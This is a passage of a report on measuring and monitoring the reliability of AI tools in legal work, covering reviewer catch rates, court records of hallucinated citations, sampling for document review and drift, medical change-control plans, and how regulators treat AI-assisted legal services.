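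The tasks were also short, and mistakes had no consequences with clients or judges. A lawyer who could face sanctions may check AI output more carefully than a student would, while one with a heavy caseload may check it less. Experiments this short can't show how a year of mostly correct answers would affect a reviewer's attention or a junior lawyer's skills.

Newer models have replaced GPT-4, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which affects both the error rates and the findings about who benefits. Schwarcz recalls that GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt stronger ones, while the tools in the next trial helped both. The findings about how people review AI output may hold for longer, but reviewers could well catch a smaller share of errors when a model is more fluent and makes fewer obvious mistakes.

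A firm can measure its own catch rate without waiting for a large trial. The housing practice from the earlier example guessed that its lawyers would catch three quarters of serious errors. To test this, it could give each of ten reviewers 25 answers from closed matters, five of them with a planted serious error. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a deleted exception, and the practice should report the results for those separately. It should also count how many of the 200 sound answers the reviewers wrongly reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate. At ten minutes per answer, the reviews would take about 42 hours in total.

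The practice shouldn't tell reviewers how many errors it has planted. Even so, reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so they are likely to catch more errors than they would in normal work.

If the reviewers catch 35 of the 50 errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. The interval would be wider if a few careless reviewers accounted for most of the misses. At a catch rate of 56%, 44 serious errors a year could get past the lawyers. The practice was willing to tolerate 25, so it would need a better tool or a better way of checking.

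## Court records and incident reports

Some of the errors that reviewers miss are discovered in court, when a judge or an opponent looks up a citation and finds nothing. Unlike the trials, court decisions and reports to regulators can therefore show errors made in live cases by lawyers who had a lot to lose.

### The main records

The best-known record is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

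Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system had made up. An opponent's allegation isn't normally enough. Most entries involve invented citations. Some courts only gave a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

Most of the people in the database were representing themselves. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 decisions involving licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

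A British barrister keeps a smaller collection, which reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classes 64% of them under self-represented litigants and 18% under lawyers or law firms. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, so its entries are weaker evidence of AI use.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The SRA says in its warning notice that senior judges made some of the reports and that some solicitors reported themselves. The investigations cover confidentiality and supervision as well as false citations. Charlotin's database would miss most confidentiality breaches, because a solicitor who pastes a client's letter into a public chatbot doesn't necessarily put anything false before a court.

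General databases of AI incidents include legal cases too. The State Farm filings described below appear in both the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* and the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026). Adding the totals from several databases would count such events more than once.

### Four cases and their causes

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. They said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. According to Charlotin, their submission cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly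 because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record. A check on an AI system's output has to use a source independent of the system.

In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a 2025 English High Court case, nobody checked before filing that the cited cases were real. The solicitor and the barrister were both referred to their regulators. The Solicitors Regulation Authority quotes the court's view that a referral is "likely to be appropriate" whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court.

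*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, shows that lawyers may not verify AI output even when their firm requires it. *Sanctions Order*, issued in June 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, describes how lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. The city's lead lawyer, a partner in a Texas firm, cited four. Her firm had recently started using an AI research tool, and the firm's policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output independently, but she didn't. The developer had built the tool for the states where the firm usually practised, which didn't include Mississippi, and the judge found that she knew this.

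The lead lawyer on the other side, who worked alone and had no AI policy, cited two invented cases from a brief that a different tool had drafted. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the filings. None of the four lawyers had looked up the six cases, and the judge discovered that they didn't exist.

Something similar happened at the law firm Butler Snow, where a partner took invented citations from ChatGPT. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* quotes the judge as finding that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". She sanctioned three of its lawyers but not the firm. A policy like these firms' depends on each lawyer remembering to follow it under pressure. A firm could make citation checks harder to skip by refusing to file a brief until someone has attached a copy of every cited decision,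 downloaded from a legal database.

CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that a lawyer for the insurer used a legal AI tool called Irys. She wrote that she had mistakenly believed it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. The homeowner's lawyers found seven invented cases across eight filings. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, notes that Irys's documentation describes citation checking as a separate function and says users don't need Westlaw. The documentation doesn't show what the lawyer saw on her screen. Still, general training about hallucinations would not have corrected her mistake, because she needed to know which checks this particular product performed.

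These explanations need some caution, because lawyers usually give them to a judge who is deciding how to punish them. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* includes a lawyer who blamed a three-day deadline and another who said he didn't know that AI tools could invent cases. In Withers, the solo practitioner also said she hadn't known this, but the judge didn't believe her. Another court later sanctioned her for invented authorities in two filings, both made about two months after she apologized in Mississippi.

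### Why the counts give no error rate

Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI, so none of these records can show how often such filings contain invented cases. The number of incidents that reach a database depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = N × p × d

Here N is the number of AI-assisted filings, p the share that contain an invented case, and d the share of those that somebody detects and records. A change in any of them will change the count, as these invented figures show:

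| | AI-assisted filings (N) | Share with an invented case (p) | Filings with an invented case | Share detected and recorded (d) | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Year 2 | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| Year 3 | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

Between the first and second years, reported incidents quadruple although the error rate halves. Reports would have doubled even if detection had stayed at 5%. In the third year, reports fall by half although filings are as reliable as before, perhaps because judges have stopped writing about every invented case.

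N has probably grown a lot. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. AI detectors make mistakes, and complaints are only one kind of filing, but growth this large would produce many more incidents even if the tools had become several times more accurate.

The value of d varies with the court and the reporting rules. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about 720 federal cases and about 340 state cases in Charlotin's data, although most American lawsuits are in state courts. One likely reason is that opinions from state trial courts rarely reach Westlaw, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes.

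The number of cases regulators record depends on who is required to report them. The High Court's remarks in Ayinde probably led to more referrals to the SRA, whether or not solicitors were making more errors. In the State Farm case, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $999.99. One more cent would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

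Charlotin's counts fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. This is plausible, but the latest figures will probably rise. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than all its entries for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of them were probably older decisions. Courts also take time to act. In Withers, the lawyers filed the invented cases in late 2025 and the judge sanctioned them in June 2026, so a decision this year may reflect last year's tools more than current ones.

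Charlotin told the ABA Journal that hallucinations are not a major problem because there are relatively few cases. In July 2025, when the database had 206 cases, he had told NPR that he suspected there were many more that it didn't cover, according to MPR News (2025). Both could be true, since thousands of unrecorded incidents might still be a tiny share of all AI-assisted filings, but the counts can't show whether they are. The counts also don't show that people representing themselves make more errors than lawyers, because nobody knows how much each group uses AI. Lee gives the same warning about the British figures.

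Researchers can calculate the rate of invented citations if they check a whole body of documents instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented citations. Preprint servers and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings could take a random sample of briefs and look up every citation. This would be much easier in the US federal courts, which keep their filings in one system, than in state courts.

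### Errors that nobody reports

Even a complete set of court decisions would give a distorted picture of which errors are common, because some are much easier to find than others. Hicks points out that anyone can catch an invented case with a free lookup tool, but finding out that a later court has overturned a real case usually requires a paid service, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice a weak argument.

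Suppose 1,000 briefs contain an invented case and another 1,000 leave out a strong argument. If someone exposes 30% of the invented cases and 1% of the omissions, the record will contain 300 invented cases and 10 omissions, though both errors are equally common. The opponent's incentives widen the gap. A lawyer who finds an invented case in the other side's brief has a strong reason to tell the judge, but one who notices that the other side has missed its best argument will keep quiet, and the other side's client may never learn of the omission.

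Withers shows that a court's own check can miss errors. After the judge listed the six invented cases, one of the local lawyers checked every citation in her side's filings. She found several misstatements of law, a fake quotation and another filing that cited one of the same invented cases. Contracts and private advice rarely get this scrutiny, because most never come before a judge.

If AI tools invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the databases will grow more slowly while many of the errors that matter to clients continue. A firm shouldn't treat a year without reported incidents as evidence that its tool is accurate.

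### What a firm can learn from incidents

Incidents are much more useful for learning how things go wrong than how often. To learn how, a firm has to read the court orders, because the database often lacks the details. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 named a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that bans only ChatGPT for research would address only part of the problem.

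The housing practice from the earlier example could turn each of these cases into a test. Based on Withers, it could ask the assistant about a state its database doesn't cover and check that it declines to answer. Based on State Farm, it could put an invented case into a draft to see whether the product's citation check flags it. It could also ask its lawyers which checks they think the product runs. To recreate the mistake in Mata, it could ask the assistant to confirm that an invented case is real. The practice should leave these results out of its estimate of the everyday failure rate, because it didn't choose these tests at random.

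Incidents also help set severity levels. Under the practice's scale, an invented case cited for a correct rule might count as a minor error, because the advice would be the same without it. The city's lawyer in Withers similarly argued that her statements of law were correct, but the judge gave her no credit for it. The judge had already cancelled the trial, and then removed all four lawyers from the case, leaving both clients 60 days to find new ones. An invented citation in anything intended for court should therefore count as critical, even if the stated law is correct.

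The size of a fine is a poor guide to how severe an incident was, because courts consider the lawyer's honesty and past conduct as well as the harm. A reporting threshold may also matter, as the $999.99 fine in the State Farm case suggests.

### Near misses

Aviation and medicine also collect reports of near misses, which are errors that somebody caught or that happened to do no harm. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report mistakes that ended safely. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Staff in England's National Health Service can record near misses in a national system. These reports are voluntary, so they don't provide an error rate either, but they reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt.

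When a lawyer finds an invented case before filing and deletes it, no court or regulator hears about it. Lawyers also have little reason to report their own mistakes. Both local lawyers in Withers reported themselves to the Mississippi Bar, and the judge gave them credit for it but still fined them $1,000 each and referred them for discipline.

A firm can keep its own log of errors without waiting for a national scheme. One line per error, recording the tool, the task, what was wrong and who noticed, would be enough, provided people don't get into trouble for adding entries. The log would also include errors that never reach a court, such as an exception missing from a letter of advice.

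A catch rate calculated from the firm's log can be too high, because the log omits errors that nobody has noticed. Suppose reviewers catch 30 serious errors in a year and clients or opponents later find three more. The catch rate calculated from the log is 91%. If another seven serious errors went out that nobody has noticed, the true rate is 75%.

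## Sampling live work and monitoring after deployment

To estimate how many errors are missing from its log, a firm has to check a random sample of work that nobody has complained about. Litigators already do this when they use software to search large collections of documents.

### Estimating what a document search missed

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the labels to predict which of the others are relevant. The lawyers read the documents most likely to be relevant and discard most of the rest unread.

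Lawyers can judge the result of a document review by its recall (the share of the relevant documents it found) and its precision (the share of the documents it selected that are relevant). They estimate elusion, the share of the discarded documents that are relevant, by reading a random sample of the discards.

Suppose the software selects 100,000 documents out of a million, with a precision of 80%. The lawyers then read 1,500 of the 900,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones:

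relevant documents found = 100,000 × 80% = 80,000

elusion = 15 / 1,500 = 1%

relevant documents missed = 900,000 × 1% = 9,000

recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

Fifteen is a small count, so the estimate is uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for elusion runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, which means between 5,500 and 14,800 missed documents and a recall between 84% and 94%. The precision figure affects the recall estimate much less. If precision were 76%, recall would still be about 89%.

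Recall can be low even when elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is also low. There are so many discarded documents that a small share of them can be a large share of the relevant ones, so an elusion of 1% does not imply a recall of 99%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which elusion is 5% and recall is only 55%.

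Recall is hardest to estimate when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents, not just the sample of 385 documents that lawyers often hear about. If only 2% of a collection is relevant, a random sample would need about 19,000 documents to contain that many. In their example of such a collection, the estimate of recall after reading 1,500 discarded documents still ranges from 41% to 83%.

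Lawyers who don't check a sample can badly overestimate what share of the relevant documents they have found. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches had found only about 20%.

### What courts accept

In 2012, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* was the first case in which a court expressly approved the use of predictive coding software for document review. The judge relied on the quality checks that the party using the software had planned.

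Later courts have described such checks in more detail. In 2018, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, ordered a sample of 3,000 documents for each review that used the software: 500 that the review had selected, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read because the software ranked them too low. A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 without being told which group each came from.

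The order treats an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents contained anything new and important or mostly repeated what the review had found. Reviews done entirely by people had to pass a similar test. That seems fair, since a study cited by Ahmadia and colleagues found that human reviewers missed 20% to 75% of relevant documents.

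Lawyers can still argue about the sample. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the discarded documents, while the defendants offered only to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs had reason to think something was missing. Even after both sides agree to a sample, they may disagree about how many of its documents are relevant. The US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020) records that the parties met several times without agreeing on that number for their elusion sample, and settled on extra searches instead. In the million-document example, if the other side counted 25 relevant documents in the sample instead of 15, the recall estimate would fall from 90% to 84%.

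Lawyers have begun to use generative AI to identify relevant documents. They write instructions describing what counts as relevant, and a language model applies them to each document. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) describes a proposed protocol in which both sides agreed to use this method. In January 2026, LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) predicted that language models would not largely replace the usual methods that year.

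In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court in California ruled in June 2026 on the use of generative AI to review documents in discovery. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the first decisions on the practice. LinkedIn had narrowed the documents with 25 search strings and then used the generative tool Relativity aiR to review them. The judge applied the same rules as for older software and let LinkedIn keep its search strings, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). The plaintiffs also asked for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers checking the tool, according to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). The judge refused, partly because they hadn't shown a specific deficiency in what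 LinkedIn produced.

This makes it hard for the other side to challenge a poor review, because the best evidence of a deficiency is in the discarded documents, which that side can't see. Other judges have required more openness. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that in 2025 the same court let Uber check samples of the opposing lawyers' decisions about which social media posts were relevant.

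Search strings can also make a tool's recall figure overstate the recall of the whole search. If the strings remove 30% of the relevant documents before the tool starts, and the tool finds 90% of the rest, the whole search has found only 63%. A sample of the documents that the tool rejected can't reveal this loss, because the removed documents never reached the tool.

Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, describes a mock hearing at which the judge accepted generative review because of its recall and precision, and argues that relying on those familiar numbers is the problem. But if the only question is whether a document is relevant, a random sample measures the software's errors regardless of how it made its decisions. Reviewers do have to check the sample without seeing the model's output, because, as Ahmadia and colleagues warn, its explanations can make them rely on it too much. Ahmadia and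 colleagues recommend testing the model's instructions on about 1,000 random documents before the full run, and usually sampling again at the end. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, but these tests would reveal a bad result from its tool as readily as from any other company's.

### Can a firm sample drafted documents?

Williams doubts that these methods carry over to drafting because, he argues, a generated document is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings". He concludes that statistical methods don't apply to it and that a judgement about one output doesn't generalise to others.

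Error statistics can't show whether a single brief is sound. If a tool makes serious errors in 4% of its memos, a lawyer still doesn't know whether the memo on her desk is one of them. But document review has the same limit, since a recall of 90% doesn't show whether a particular discarded email was relevant.

A firm can still sample ongoing outputs. At the end of each month, the housing practice has a fixed set of answers. It can draw some at random, have an expert decide whether each contains a serious error, and estimate the error rate for the month. Differences among the answers don't prevent this, just as differences among emails don't prevent sampling in a lawsuit. Williams himself seems to accept this, because he wants evaluation systems to report failure rates by task.

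His point about the work of checking is stronger, because checking a memo for omissions can mean redoing the research, while a lawyer can usually judge an email by reading it. Since courts punish lawyers for even one invented case, an excellent result from a sample wouldn't excuse a lawyer from checking a brief before filing it. The sample result is useful for deciding whether to keep the tool, which tasks to use it for and how much time to allow for checking.

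### How performance changes after launch

An error rate measured in March may be wrong by June. This is called drift, and it can come from changes in the model, the questions, the users or the law.

A language model's behavior can change a lot while its name stays the same. Williams cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on Legal Research Bench, which suggests that upgrading to a new model can also make performance worse.

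The best-known cautionary example in medicine is a sepsis alarm in Epic's hospital records software. In a 2021 paper, Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

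A newer example is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool's first version detected 67% of cases in the developer's validation data but 41% in a separate group of 300 patients. It detected 55% on the thinner-slice scans for which it is intended.

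The two medical examples show that a tool can perform much worse on new patients than on its developer's data. A hospital can discover this by checking its own cases after launch. Neither example followed the same hospital over time, so they don't measure drift.

### A monitoring plan for the housing practice

Suppose the housing practice now uses its assistant for questions about evictions, repairs, rent and deposits, and new test cases have confirmed that about 2% of its answers contain serious errors. The assistant answers around 1,800 of these questions a year, or 150 a month.

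The practice should log the date, the deployed configuration and the retrieved sources for each answer. If errors rise in May, it can use the log to check whether the vendor changed the model in April or the lawyers started asking different questions. Because some vendors may not announce every change, the practice can also ask the system the same twenty questions each week and investigate if the advice suddenly changes.

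It then draws a random sample of each month's answers, separately for each task. It doesn't know in advance which answers contain severe errors, but it knows on which tasks a mistake could lead to a client losing their home, so it can sample eviction deadlines more heavily and correct for this when calculating the overall error rate. For each sampled question, it should keep both the assistant's answer and the lawyer's final advice, so that it can measure how often the assistant is wrong and how many errors get past the lawyer.

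An expert who didn't handle the matter grades the sample. As in the original test, the reference answer comes first, and the expert shouldn't know whether the lawyer accepted the assistant's answer. To check the expert as well, the practice can mix in some answers it already knows to be right or wrong, an idea taken from the Broiler Chicken order. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a second pass in which the grader sees the original decision, may change the grade, and logs every change.

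The practice also keeps a fixed test set, which it reruns after each change to the model or the instructions. When the law changes, it updates the reference answers before rerunning the set. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting drop in the score points to a change in the system. The monthly sample is still needed to reveal problems with new kinds of question, such as those about a rent subsidy introduced after the practice wrote the test set.

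Overrides, meaning answers that a lawyer rejects or substantially rewrites, take almost no effort to record, but they are hard to interpret. Williams notes that a high acceptance rate may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. If overrides fall by half, the practice should check whether the sampled work also contains fewer errors. Complaints from clients and opponents are more serious, but they arrive late, and many errors never lead to a complaint.

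Finally, the practice decides in advance what will make it stop. Otherwise, people who have come to depend on the assistant will find reasons to carry on. Its rules might be:

| What happens | What the practice does |
|---|---|
| One critical error, even if a lawyer caught it | Suspends that task until it finds the cause |
| Three or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 33 | Reruns the fixed test set and grades a larger sample |
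| Thirteen or more serious errors in the last 390 graded answers | Suspends the assistant |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Suspends the assistant until it has rerun the fixed test set |
| Complaints or overrides double in a month | Has an expert review all the answers concerned |

### What it costs to notice a change

The figure of 390 comes from a standard formula. Let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ the higher rate the practice wants to detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it needs to grade about:

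n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

To detect a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 4%, a practice needs to sample about 390 answers. It would expect about 8 serious errors at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, so it can set the alarm at 13.

Live questions don't come with reference answers, so each one takes an expert about 40 minutes, as in the original test:

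| Rise in serious errors | Answers to grade | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 930 hours |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 260 hours |
| 2% to 6% | 120 | 80 hours |
| 2% to 10% | 40 | 27 hours |

If the practice grades 33 answers a month, it will take a year to reach 390. If the error rate doubled at the start of that year, the assistant would make about 72 serious errors over the year instead of 36. The practice could reach 390 in under three months by grading every answer, but it would be doing all the research twice.

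These numbers also depend on the practice knowing that its normal error rate is 2%. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 900 answers from before the change and about 900 from after it.

A small practice therefore can't expect to notice a modest decline quickly from sampling alone. A sudden breakdown is much easier to detect. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the threshold of three errors in 33 answers would catch it in the first month about two times in three. At the normal rate of 2%, the same threshold would give a false alarm roughly once every three years, which is acceptable because the first response to an alarm is only more testing. False alarms become more of a problem when a firm runs many separate checks. If each quarter has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 19%.

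Pooling would help here, as it does with test cases. Twelve practices of this size with the same configuration, each grading 33 answers, would together have 396 within a month. The vendor could do the same across all its customers, if they allowed it to see their questions. But pooling can hide a problem that affects only one practice, such as missing local court decisions.

### Change control plans in medicine

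Retesting after every update is also a problem for makers of medical AI. In the United States, they normally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to an authorised device, which can delay improvements. A predetermined change control plan lets them get certain changes approved in advance.

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that the manufacturer list the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version has the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it exactly. Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a change needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

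Fibresolve's maker used such a plan for its second version, which takes into account the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If any of these details are missing, the software runs the first version instead. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse at either detecting the disease or ruling it out. It met both requirements comfortably, detecting 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the old version, and correctly ruling out the disease in 88.0% of patients without it, compared with 86.6%.

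The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published figures imply that the new version was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that the update did no serious harm than that it helped.

The test is also fairly lenient. A fall of 10 points in detection would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients with the disease. The patient records date from 2005 to 2018, so the result can't show how the new version performs with today's scanners and patients. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, separate FDA draft guidance from 2025 discusses plans for detecting that kind of drift after launch.

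Most AI medical devices still don't have a change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%, had one.

A law firm could write something similar into its contract with a vendor. For example, the vendor could be free to correct the user interface or add new court decisions, but would have to give two weeks' notice before changing the language model. The firm would use the time to run its fixed test set on both versions, and could keep the old one if the new one failed. This would be hard to enforce if the vendor rents its model from another company that withdraws old versions on its own schedule. The firm should at least have the right to stop using and paying for the product while it tests the replacement.

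### What audit firms measure

Large audit firms have more money for monitoring than a housing practice, but they don't necessarily do it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, asked the six largest firms how they approve and monitor the software that their auditors use to assess risks and gather evidence. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) reported that none had a formal way to measure how these tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences.

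The firms tested tools before introducing them, and usually again after a change. But they generally relied on the person responsible for a tool to notice when it needed retesting. Two firms asked these people to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed, and one required a full new approval at least every three years.

The firms' answers date from 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other office tasks, so some may have started measuring since. In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on using generative and agentic AI in audits, which *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. The FRC puts the case for monitoring mildly, saying it "may provide valuable information" about when to use a tool and whether to approve it again. It lists reasons for a new approval,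 including observed performance problems, the passage of time, and changes to the tool, its use or the auditing standards.

Audit quality is hard to measure because an auditor who misses a false figure in a company's accounts may not find out for years, if ever. But firms often create useful evidence when they try out a new AI tool. The FRC notes that when only a few teams have access to the tool, they often carry out the usual procedures in full alongside it. A firm could record every problem that only one method found, and have an expert who doesn't know which method found it judge whether it mattered. After launch, the firm could repeat the comparison on a random sample of audits each year.

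## What regulators and courts ask for

The Financial Reporting Council suggests that audit firms monitor their AI tools but lets them decide what to measure. Most regulators of professional work take a similar approach. They require a procedure, such as review by a qualified person, or forbid a bad result, such as an invented case in a brief, more often than they require measured performance, such as an error rate on a defined set of cases. When they forbid a result, they leave professionals to work out how to avoid it.

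| Rules | Who has to comply | Is measured performance required? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's court rule on AI (Part 161) | Lawyers and people representing themselves | No |
| SRA rules for England and Wales | Solicitors and law firms | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Mainly the company that provides the system | Yes, from December 2027, but the provider chooses the threshold |
| US guidance on bank models | Banks | Recommended, but not for generative AI |
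| US medical device law | The manufacturer | Usually, before sale |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Whoever offers AI output as evidence | Often, in effect, but the rule is not in force |

### New York's rule for court papers

Part 161 of New York's court rules took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers briefs, affidavits and other papers that lawyers and parties prepare for a court. It doesn't ban AI or require anyone to disclose its use. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) explains that the rule does neither because people who file papers have the same duties whether or not they used AI.

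The duty to review AI-assisted court papers for fabricated material applies only before judges who have adopted the model rule attached to Part 161. New York State Unified Court System's *A New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the duty as if it applied in every case. The difference may be small in practice, because anyone who signs a court paper in New York already certifies that it contains no false statements of material fact or frivolous legal arguments.

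Under the model rule, users should understand their tool's capabilities and limitations, which is the closest the rule comes to calling for evidence. A lawyer might try to meet this expectation by taking a course or by testing the tool on 300 closed files, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

The courts treat their own staff in much the same way. The courts' technology division has to approve any AI tool that judges and employees use, and all judges and employees have to take AI training. But Williams points out that approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for a particular task.

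### The SRA's notice and two AI law firms

Solicitors who fail to have proper regard to the SRA's warning notice of 17 August 2026 risk disciplinary action, although the notice isn't a new rule. It says that before citing a case in court, solicitors should be sure that the case is genuine and relevant, that others can verify the citation, and that the case advances the argument. This is broader than New York's model rule, which deals with fabrication, because a real case on the wrong point would also fall short of the SRA's standard.

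Firms also need effective governance, supervision and controls for the risks of AI. They should put client information into a system only if contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. The SRA doesn't ask for an error rate or prescribe any test, so a firm that measures its tool's performance and a firm that has a solicitor check everything by hand could both comply.

The SRA looks more closely when a firm wants to deliver its services through AI. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA first sought reassurance about how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, and it takes each step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the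 system produces, and the firm agreed to closer oversight of its first claims.

The ban on proposing case law controls the risk of invented cases without measuring it. A system that never proposes a case can't invent one, however unreliable its language model is. But it could still misread an invoice or miscalculate interest, and the SRA's announcement gives no maximum error rate for such mistakes.

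Philip Young, Garfield's chief executive, told Thomas (*Future of law*, 2026) that a rule-based program has overall control of the language model and that a lawyer checks the documents the model creates. He thinks human review may soon be more of a risk than a benefit, because the lawyers rarely change anything. That is weak evidence, since they may be missing errors. Removing the lawyers would improve the work only if they introduced more errors than they fixed. Garfield could test this by having an independent expert grade a sample of documents before and after review.

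In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which assesses eligibility for visas and citizenship. An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that LawFairy went through the same process as any other law firm. It applies fixed rules where the immigration rules set objective criteria, and flags questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, for human input. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, praised such a system for being reproducible but warned that it might not recognise when a case falls under an exception missing from its rules. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal that error, so LawFairy would need test cases chosen for their unusual facts.

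### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires measurement, but not for most of the work law firms do. Its strictest general requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution also count, so a tool that helps an arbitrator decide a claim could be high-risk.

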